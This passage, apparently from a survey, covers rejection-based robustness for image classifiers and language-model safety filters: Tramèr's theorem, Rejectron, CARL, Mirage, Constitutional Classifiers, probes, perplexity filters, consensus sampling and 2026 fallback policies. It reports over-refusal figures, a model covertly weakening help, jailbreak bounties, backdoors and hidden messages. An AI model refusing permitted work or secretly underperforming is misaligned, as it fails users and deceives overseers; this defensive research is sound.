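So $x'$ is also in the region where the detector gives no wrong answers, and the class it receives must be the class of $x$. The classifier is therefore robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the detector is robust at $\epsilon$, and its robust error is no higher than the detector's. Its clean error is no higher either, because it copies every answer the detector gives.

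An example on a number line helps explain why the distance halves. Suppose that ordinary inputs of class A are at 0, those of class B are at 10, and a detector accepts only inputs within 1 of either point. An attacker who starts at 0 has to move 9 before the detector accepts the input as B, so the detector is robust at distance 8. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the classifier searches up to 4 in each direction, from 0 to 8. It finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, so it correctly answers A. If the attacker could move the input to 5 and the classifier searched up to 5 in each direction, it would find accepted inputs of both classes and could not tell which was right.

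Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning 000 into 111 takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is nearer.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose an attacker moved $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and the detector accepted the result as a wrong class. The classifier would then give that wrong class everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of the result, including the point halfway back to $x$. That point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier was not robust on $x$. The detector also rejects unaltered images close to a boundary between classes, so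 its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What the theorem leaves open

The first construction works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes sticker or patch attacks when their size is measured by the number of adjacent pixels covered, because two small patches in different places do not make one patch of twice the size. The theorem also assumes that rejecting an altered image carries no penalty and that the detector evaluates each input separately.

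The search is the main difficulty because, for a neural network, nobody knows an efficient way to find an accepted image within a given distance or to show that there is none. The classifier is therefore fully specified, but nobody could run it in practice, so robust detectors could in principle exist where practical robust classifiers do not.

Tramèr nevertheless argues that a surprising claim about a detector deserves as much suspicion as the corresponding claim about a classifier, because data, not computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be. Other researchers have proved this for one artificial task. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so more computation would not obviously help with new ones. The construction needs no extra training data, and it uses its unlimited computing time only when answering. This evidence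 is not proof, and some other artificial tasks do require impractical amounts of computation for robust classification. Tramèr doubts that natural images are like that, because human vision copes with small changes to them efficiently.

### Checking 14 published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. The check requires each detector's robust accuracy, which few of the papers reported. An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies the clean version, if the detector rejects the clean version, or if the detector misses the attack. The sum of these three rates is an upper limit on the robust error, because some images may be counted more than once.

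For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021 with a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10. It rejected at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of attacks limited to a straight-line distance of 4. These three rates add up to at most 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. By the theorem, it should be possible to build a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, but the best one that Tramèr knew of had 10%. Raghuram and colleagues had used adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak.

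The same detector's claimed robust accuracy on MNIST, at least 74% at distance 8.9, is implausible for a simpler reason. That distance is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the image with an unaltered image of another digit, which the detector should accept.

This table gives the results for all the CIFAR-10 detectors in the audit:

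| Detector's limit | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Straight-line distance 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Straight-line distance 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Straight-line distance 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| 4/255 per pixel | at least 96% | 85% |
| 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
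| 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 per pixel | at least 80% | 44% |

Across three datasets, the claims for 12 of the 14 detectors, including feature squeezing, implied a classifier more robust than any Tramèr knew of. Tramèr describes these implied classifiers as far better than the state of the art, but for three of them the margin was 7 percentage points or less. None of the papers had claimed a breakthrough in classification, and most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Later work broke many of the detectors, which supports Tramèr's suspicion.

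The comparison can give reason to doubt a claim but cannot disprove it, and a detector that passes it may still be weak. The classifier figures date from about 2021, so better classifiers may since have closed some of the smaller gaps.

Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a leading certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At double those limits, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. The detector also ran efficiently. Rejection therefore helps by about the factor of two that the theorem allows.

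### Guarantees against arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a result that looks much more favourable to rejection. Their method, Rejectron, protects a classifier against an attacker who may replace test inputs with any others, however different. Unlike the detectors above, it receives the whole batch of test inputs before deciding which to answer.

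The learner first trains an ordinary two-class classifier $h$ on labelled examples. The attacker, who knows $h$, the training data and the algorithm, then replaces any number of the test inputs, and the learner receives the resulting batch without labels. Rejectron searches for a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a chosen share of the full batch. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such classifier. If the chosen share is 5%, there are fewer than 20 rounds, because each round rejects more than 5% of the full batch.

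The guarantee assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the known class of classifiers that Rejectron searches. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, because $h$ makes no errors there. If $h$ were wrong on more than the chosen share of the inputs still accepted, the true rule would be a rival, and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it will reject few of those too.

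With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, both the share of test inputs that the learner gets wrong and the share of the original test inputs that it would reject are at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its capacity. It is the largest number of points to which classifiers in the class can assign labels in every possible combination. A linear rule on nine features has a VC dimension of 10. With 10,000 examples and $\delta$ at 0.05, the limit on each share is about 17%, and with a million it is about 2%. For a large neural network, $d$ can exceed the number of training examples, and the limit is then above 100% and useless. No method can do much better in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some classes need on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$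 examples, of both the training and the test kind, to keep errors and rejections together below $\epsilon$.

Examining inputs as a batch matters because an attacker who finds one misclassified image can submit it thousands of times. A detector that checks images one at a time either catches every copy or misses them all. Rejectron can detect when many inputs fall in a region where the training data do not determine the correct label. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues repeated misclassified handwritten letters in this way. A version of the method that needs no labels reached high accuracy while rejecting mostly the attacker's inputs.

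These results don't contradict Tramèr's theorem. The classifier in that proof runs the detector on neighbouring images that nobody submitted, and it works only if every accepted answer near the original is right. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee few errors on the batch that the learner received or, in a second version, on new inputs from the same source as the batch. An image found by searching nearby is not in the batch and does not come from that source, so the accepted answer could be wrong. For the same reason, the guarantee would not cover an attacker who could see which inputs the finished model accepts and then craft new ones.

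Because the method needs a batch of inputs, it could work for a service that checks uploaded images once a day but not for a car that has to read a road sign immediately. The labelling rule must also stay the same between training and testing and belong exactly to the known class of classifiers. If the best classifier in the class is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee error and rejection rates much below the order of 10%.

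### Training with an abstain option

Other researchers train a network to abstain on attacked images. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, started from a simple baseline, an adversarially trained classifier that abstains on every image within a distance $\gamma$ of a boundary between classes. Increasing $\gamma$ raises the clean error, because more unaltered images are that close to a boundary. But it lowers the error under attack, because an attacker has to push an image at least $\gamma$ past the boundary before the model accepts a wrong answer. At $\gamma=\epsilon/2$, the baseline is the detector from Tramèr's converse.

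Checking the distance to the boundary means running an attack on every input, which is slow. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore developed Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), which gives the network an extra output class, "abstain". Training works as usual on clean images, but for attacked images the version in the table below uses the penalty $(-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_a$ is the probability of abstaining. The penalty is close to zero if either probability is close to 1, so the network can keep it low by answering correctly or by abstaining. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much attacked images count relative to clean ones.

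To test CARL, they ran six attacks that tried to cause a wrong answer without triggering an abstention, and counted an image as an error if any of them succeeded. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255:

| Model | Clean images correct | Clean images refused | Clean images wrong | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no abstention | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
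| Baseline, $\gamma$ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, $\gamma$ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, $\lambda$ = 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, $\lambda$ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, $\lambda$ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

CARL was only slightly better than the baseline on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it more than halved the error under attack for the same clean error. Both methods had a very high false rejection rate when their error under attack was low. To reduce that error to about 12%, the model had to refuse nearly half of all ordinary photographs. CARL made mistakes much less often on clean images, and all three versions in the table abstained on at least 99.9% of images of pure noise, which ordinary networks often classify confidently.

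These results are also compatible with Tramèr's theorem. A model is robust with rejection on an image only if it classifies the clean image correctly and no attack on that image succeeds. For the models in the table, this can hold for at most about 64% of images. A classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at half the limit, so these claims imply no breakthrough.

### The price of rejecting more

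In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that a trade-off like the one in the table is unavoidable for a two-class model with a fixed boundary between the classes. They counted refusals of clean inputs as errors, but not refusals of altered ones. Whichever additional region the designer chooses for abstention, the model refuses clean inputs there that it would have classified correctly, so its clean error rises. It also refuses altered inputs there that it would have misclassified, so its error under attack falls.

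The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it no longer applies if the designer retrains the model, because retraining moves the boundary. In the table, CARL with $\lambda = 1/2$ did better than the baseline with $\gamma = 4/255$ on both measures, but only by 1 or 2 percentage points.

Tramèr's theorem gives a second trade-off, which retraining cannot avoid. For some tasks, other researchers have proved that any classifier with a low enough clean error must have a high robust error at distance $\epsilon$. A detector with the same clean error must then have at least as high a robust error at distance $2\epsilon$, because otherwise one could convert it into a classifier that broke the rule. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance as $\epsilon/2$, but the theorem implies $2\epsilon$.)

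### Charging for refusals

Tramèr, like Laidlaw and Feizi, does not penalize a model for rejecting an altered image, even if the change is tiny. In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) instead give a fixed penalty for every rejection and a penalty of 1 for every wrong answer. They train a classifier together with a separate function that decides when to reject, and assume that the attacker targets both. For two classes, the rejection penalty has to be above 0, or the model could reject everything without penalty, and below 1/2, or it would do at least as well by guessing.

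A fixed penalty for rejection treats all altered images alike, although rejecting an image with an invisible change is a worse failure than rejecting one that the attacker has badly distorted. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed stratified rejection, in which the penalty falls as the change gets larger. One version, the rule under which confidence-calibrated training rejected nearly everything, sets the penalty at 1 for changes up to 5% of the attacker's limit and at 0 for larger ones. Another lowers the penalty gradually, to $(1-r/\epsilon)^t$ for a change of size $r$, where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit. With $t$ at 2, the penalty is 0.81 for a change of a tenth of the limit and 0.25 for a change of half the limit.

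Their own defence is an efficient approximation of the detector in Tramèr's converse. It briefly attacks each image it receives and rejects the image if the predicted class changes. Suppose every clean image is correctly classified and just over 6 brightness steps from a boundary. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps, and the defence searches within 2 steps of the image it receives. If the attacker uses only 4 steps, the image is still more than 2 steps from the boundary, and the model answers correctly. If the attacker uses all 8, the image is less than 2 steps past the boundary, and the model rejects it. The stratified charge rewards models that, like this one, reject images only after larger changes.

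Chen and colleagues measured the average loss when the attacker chooses, for each image, whichever is worse of a wrong answer and a refusal. The table uses the gradual charge with $t$ at 2, and lower is better:

| Dataset and per-pixel limit | Ordinary adversarial training with a threshold | Confidence-calibrated training | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.097 | 0.945 | 0.133 |
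| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.187 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.542 | 0.977 | 0.454 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.882 | 0.999 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.507 | 0.984 | 0.443 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.895 | 0.998 | 0.836 |

The check helped in every case except MNIST at the smaller limit, where it rejected some images with larger changes that the network could have classified correctly. The improvement on the colour images was modest, and the loss remained above 0.8 at the larger limit. The check also takes extra time, because it runs 10 gradient steps for each colour image and 20 for each MNIST image.

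Chen and colleagues attacked their own defence by looking for images that received the same wrong class before and after the check. When refusing an altered image did not count as an error, the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. That is also well below the 79% for classifiers at half that limit, so the claim passes Tramèr's test.

### Refusals as a cover for discrimination

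In all these designs, the owner wants the model to refuse only when it should. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers an owner who uses refusals to deny people a service. A lender that openly turned down applicants from a certain group might attract a regulator's attention. It could instead say that its model was unsure about them and send them through a review slow enough to make them give up.

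Rabanser and colleagues built such a model with a method called Mirage. The owner trains the model as usual on most people, but for the targeted group uses labels that give the correct class only a small lead. With two classes and a lead of 0.2, the target is 0.6 for the correct class and 0.4 for the other. Confidence-calibrated training sets the same kind of target for slightly altered images. The Mirage model still predicts the right class for people in the targeted group, but any confidence threshold above about 0.6 will reject most of them.

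In one experiment, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The target group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. After the manipulation, accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8% overall and from 93.6% to 93.7% within the group. The model was therefore more accurate in the group where it reported low confidence than for borrowers in general, and an audit of accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

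An audit of calibration could detect this, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. But a lender may not want to reveal its model, and could invent confidence values if the auditor simply asked for them. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The lender first commits to a model, so it can't substitute another one later in the audit. For each example in a reference dataset, it proves that the reported probabilities came from that model. The protocol then groups the answers by confidence and proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy in every group is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

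For the loan model, the manipulation raised the expected calibration error from 0.009 to 0.029, and the gap in the affected confidence group was 0.11. The gap would have been about 0.34 if that group had contained only the targeted people, so other borrowers with similar confidence probably reduced the gap. An auditor who tolerated gaps of up to 0.15 would have passed this model.

The proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per example for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 examples. For a larger network that estimated age from photographs of faces, Rabanser and colleagues reported 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per example. At that rate, 1,000 examples would take almost four days.

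The reference data must also include enough people from the targeted group, and detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed them. A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. Refusals can also be unfair when a model passes. A lender that had collected little data about a group could train a well-calibrated model that was genuinely uncertain about the group's members, and still turn them away. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method when the training data underrepresent some of the people it will be used on, and recommend collecting more diverse data, even at greater expense.

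## Filters that make a language model refuse

A detector of altered images is useful only if the attacker has to alter something. A large language model, which generates text in reply to a prompt, can also cause harm by answering a plainly worded question about making a weapon. Developers train these models to refuse such questions, but users can often get around the training with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, therefore runs its models with separate filters that can stop an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a successor that needs much less computation.

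The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to most of the questions in a field such as chemical or biological weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that these are the most dangerous kind. Someone without expertise would need help with many steps and could not check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to them.

### Training a filter from written rules

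The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language describing permitted and restricted content. The one for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses a language model without refusal training to write requests that fall under each rule and answers to them, so every example comes with a label. It then translates and rephrases the examples, adds jailbreak attempts written by another model, and mixes in harmless text from contractors. To cover a new threat, the developer changes the rules, generates new examples and retrains the filter.

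The first version has two filters, both of them language models retrained as classifiers. The input filter checks the whole prompt. The output filter has a harder job, because users see an answer appear token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and the filter can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Training minimises

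$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens of a $T$-token answer, and $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The sum penalises wrong estimates at every point in the answer. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the filter good at predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting.

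The system cannot resume an answer after stopping it. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer ends at the second token, even though the estimate would have fallen at the third. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far, to match how the system uses the filter.

A confidence threshold rejects inputs that the model is unsure about, whereas Anthropic's filter blocks text when it assigns a high probability to the class "forbidden content". It can therefore block a fluent, familiar-looking request and allow a bizarre but harmless one. It also covers only the content that the rules describe. Tramèr's theorem about detectors hardly applies to such a filter, because it assumes a limit on how far an attacker can move an input, and a jailbreaker can write any text.

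### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimate that 183 actively participated. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an unguarded model's answer. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

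None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, though nine covered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report covered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a fault in the cut-off let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged the answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller filters with more detailed rules about harmless content and adjusted thresholds. They tested these on 5,681 chemical-weapons jailbreak attempts using techniques left out of the training data. The guarded model blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about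 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

These results come from two systems. People tried to break the prototype for weeks, but it refused almost half of all users. The practical version refused few users, but it faced only a prepared set of attacks and covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues trained filters in the same way on the prototype's broader rules, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. In a later summary of the first version, Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

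Sharma and colleagues also tested filters of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Using a smaller model to save compute therefore weakens this kind of defence.

### Reusing the model's own calculations

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the filtering harder to fool and reduced the compute it needs. They first replaced the two filters with one that checks the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but took 50% more compute.

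Cunningham and colleagues made up for that extra compute with a cascade, in which a filter that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar filters for Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images. In the first cascade Cunningham's team built, the smaller filter was about a third the size of the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of $1/3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.43$ units, and the smaller filter accounts for 77% of that. To save much more, the team had to make the first check use almost no compute.

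They did this with a linear probe, a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of a language model's activations into a probability of harm. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The guarded model has already computed them, so no second model has to process the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate filter with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

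One odd token could set off a probe this simple, so Cunningham and colleagues average its raw scores over 16 tokens. Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Standard training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give token $t$ a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A token with a score of −3 then counts about 400 times less than one with a score of 3, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

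In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate filter. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter). Combining a probe with a filter worked better than combining two separate filters, apparently because a probe and a filter make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by paying people to attack each one with eight questions. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

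| Design | Compute (two separate filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter for prompt and answer | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. If the original filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues measured, filters that use 3.5% as much would add less than 1%.

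The evidence on robustness is weaker, because it depends on very few events. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the separate filters and one in 198,000 queries against the final system. At the rate for the separate filters, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and if the discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme found some for the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Attacks adapted to published defences for language models have typically succeeded, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

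Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. That comparison overstates the new design's effect, because their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the drop therefore came from other changes. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade without the probe.

### Filters for unusual text

Some language-model filters do reject unfamiliar input. They use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

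$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives each of the $n$ tokens a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Some automated attacks add gibberish to a prompt, and this gibberish has a very high perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that scores the whole prompt and another that scores each stretch of ten tokens separately. The second is more sensitive. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with probability 1/20 and a stretch of ten strange ones with probability 1/5,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only 35, but the strange stretch has a perplexity of 5,000.

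The paper set the threshold for the second filter at the highest value in a collection of harmful requests without gibberish, so such requests pass by design and the model has to refuse them itself. Almost all attacks adapted to perplexity filters got past the version that scores the whole prompt, but only 20% got past the version that scores short stretches of it.

Google had similar results with its Gemini models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. According to the paper, the filter may also reject code, web addresses and mathematics, which have high perplexity. In a small test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples. Ordinary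 inputs varied so much in perplexity that any threshold would have produced many false alarms or many misses. The paper concludes that the filter could support other defences but is not practical alone.

Perplexity filters need very little extra computation, because a language model already computes the necessary probabilities. They can help against gibberish, but they do not measure whether a request is harmful.

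### Requiring several models to agree

Both kinds of filter inspect text, and some harmful outputs pass any inspection. A compromised model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking answer so well that, provably, nobody could detect it from the answer alone. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that doesn't require anyone to recognise harmful output. It combines $k$ models, of which at least $s$ should be safe, though nobody has to know which:

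1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models would have given exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If the answer is not accepted, try again, and abstain after $R$ failed rounds.

Suppose there are three models and $s$ is 2. A compromised model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.5, and each of the two safe models gives it with probability 0.0001. Picking a model at random and using its answer would produce the harmful answer about 17% of the time. When that answer comes up, consensus sampling accepts it with probability 0.0001/0.1667, or about 1 in 1,700. It always accepts an answer that all three models give with equal probability.

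Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average probability for the $s$ safest models. In the example, ten rounds give a limit of 0.1%. The guarantee holds for any definition of harm, even one that nobody has written down, whereas Anthropic's filters depend on written rules.

The main drawback is that the system may abstain often. The probability of abstaining after $R$ rounds is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is the chance of accepting an answer in one round and depends on how much the models' probabilities overlap. If $Z$ is 0.5, ten rounds almost always produce an answer. If $Z$ is 0.01, the system abstains 90% of the time after ten rounds. Reducing that to 50% takes 69 rounds, which also raises the limit on harm to 69 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even harmless language models had very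 little overlap. Low overlap is a serious obstacle for long texts because two models can easily word the same correct answer differently.

The method also does little against jailbreaks, because many of them work on several companies' models. If every model would give the harmful answer, the models agree and the system outputs it. The method is better suited to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and triggers later, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ of the models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), records the acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and uses them to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on a given task.

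### Why most stopped requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter stops mostly legitimate requests if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are hostile, and that a filter detects 90% of hostile requests and wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate ones. It stops 90 hostile requests and 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of stopped requests that are hostile is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

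Even if the filter caught all 100 hostile requests, the share of stopped requests that are hostile would rise only to 1.0%. Reducing false rejections helps much more. With detection unchanged and a false rejection rate of 0.05%, the filter would stop about 500 legitimate requests, and 15% of the stopped requests would be hostile. For half of them to be hostile, the false rejection rate would have to be about 0.009%.

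A cascade is useful because a flag from the first filter only leads to a second check, so the developer can set a low threshold and miss fewer attacks. In the version without a probe, the first filter flagged about 10% of traffic, which would be intolerable if every flag led to a refusal. A refusal is still weak evidence against a user, because many of the users stopped are legitimate, and developers need a reasonable way to treat them.

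### What models released in 2026 do when a filter fires

Anthropic now often passes a flagged request to a weaker model, which it calls a fallback. The reasoning is that a less capable model can help a legitimate user without helping an attacker much. OpenAI instead pauses or stops the task in its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

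| Model | What the filter flags | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers on most interfaces |
| Claude Fable 5 | Professional or risky biology | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Risky biology, or some work on building advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
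| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | The system refuses |
| GPT-6 Astra | Suspected cyber misuse or unauthorised actions | The user may have to review the action in ChatGPT or Codex; the task stops if it came through the API |

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice when the model changes. The filters also check files, search results and other material the model processes, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Requests for the model's reasoning are not passed to a fallback model because the concern is copying.

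Programmers who use Claude through its API have to turn on the fallback to a second model. Otherwise they receive a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If the fallback is on and the filter stops a streamed answer partway, the second model continues from the text so far. Anthropic charges for some refusals that come before any output, but only in categories where it has measured few false positives. These categories include biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests wrongly blocked requests are more common in cybersecurity.

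Anthropic also tried a filter response that users could not see. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it deliberately gave weaker help with developing advanced language models without telling the user, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users flagged by mistake would have had no way to discover the error or complain. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

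Developers' reports on false refusals are hard to compare, because many of the figures are relative. Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that a rewritten constitution had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but it did not give the number of fallbacks before or after, or the share that were mistakes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but attributes part of the drop to a policy change that allows users to search for software vulnerabilities, so that part does not show that the filter became more accurate.

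Outside testers found high refusal rates in Fable 5 soon after its release. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35% of tasks and sometimes labelled ordinary science questions as biology or cybersecurity.

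System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also cover refusals by the model itself. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 wrongly refused requests at one of the lowest rates of any recent model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor in tests of a coding tool, but Anthropic found that it also refused legitimate ones more often.

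These results can give a misleading picture of what ordinary users experience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of filtering, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But that test used Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version for approved organisations. The general public gets Fable 5.1, whose cybersecurity filters Anthropic set to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. These filters trigger by mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

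## Giving false answers to unusual queries to prevent copying

Refusing a suspicious query does little to stop someone from copying a model, because the copier can ignore the refusal and send another. A false answer does more damage if the copier believes it and uses it to train the copy. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes a defence that gives true answers to familiar-looking queries and false answers to the rest. The defence made copies much worse when the attacker had no realistic data. An attacker with realistic data receives true answers, and the companies accused of copying language models in 2026 could easily get such data.

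### Training a copy on a model's answers

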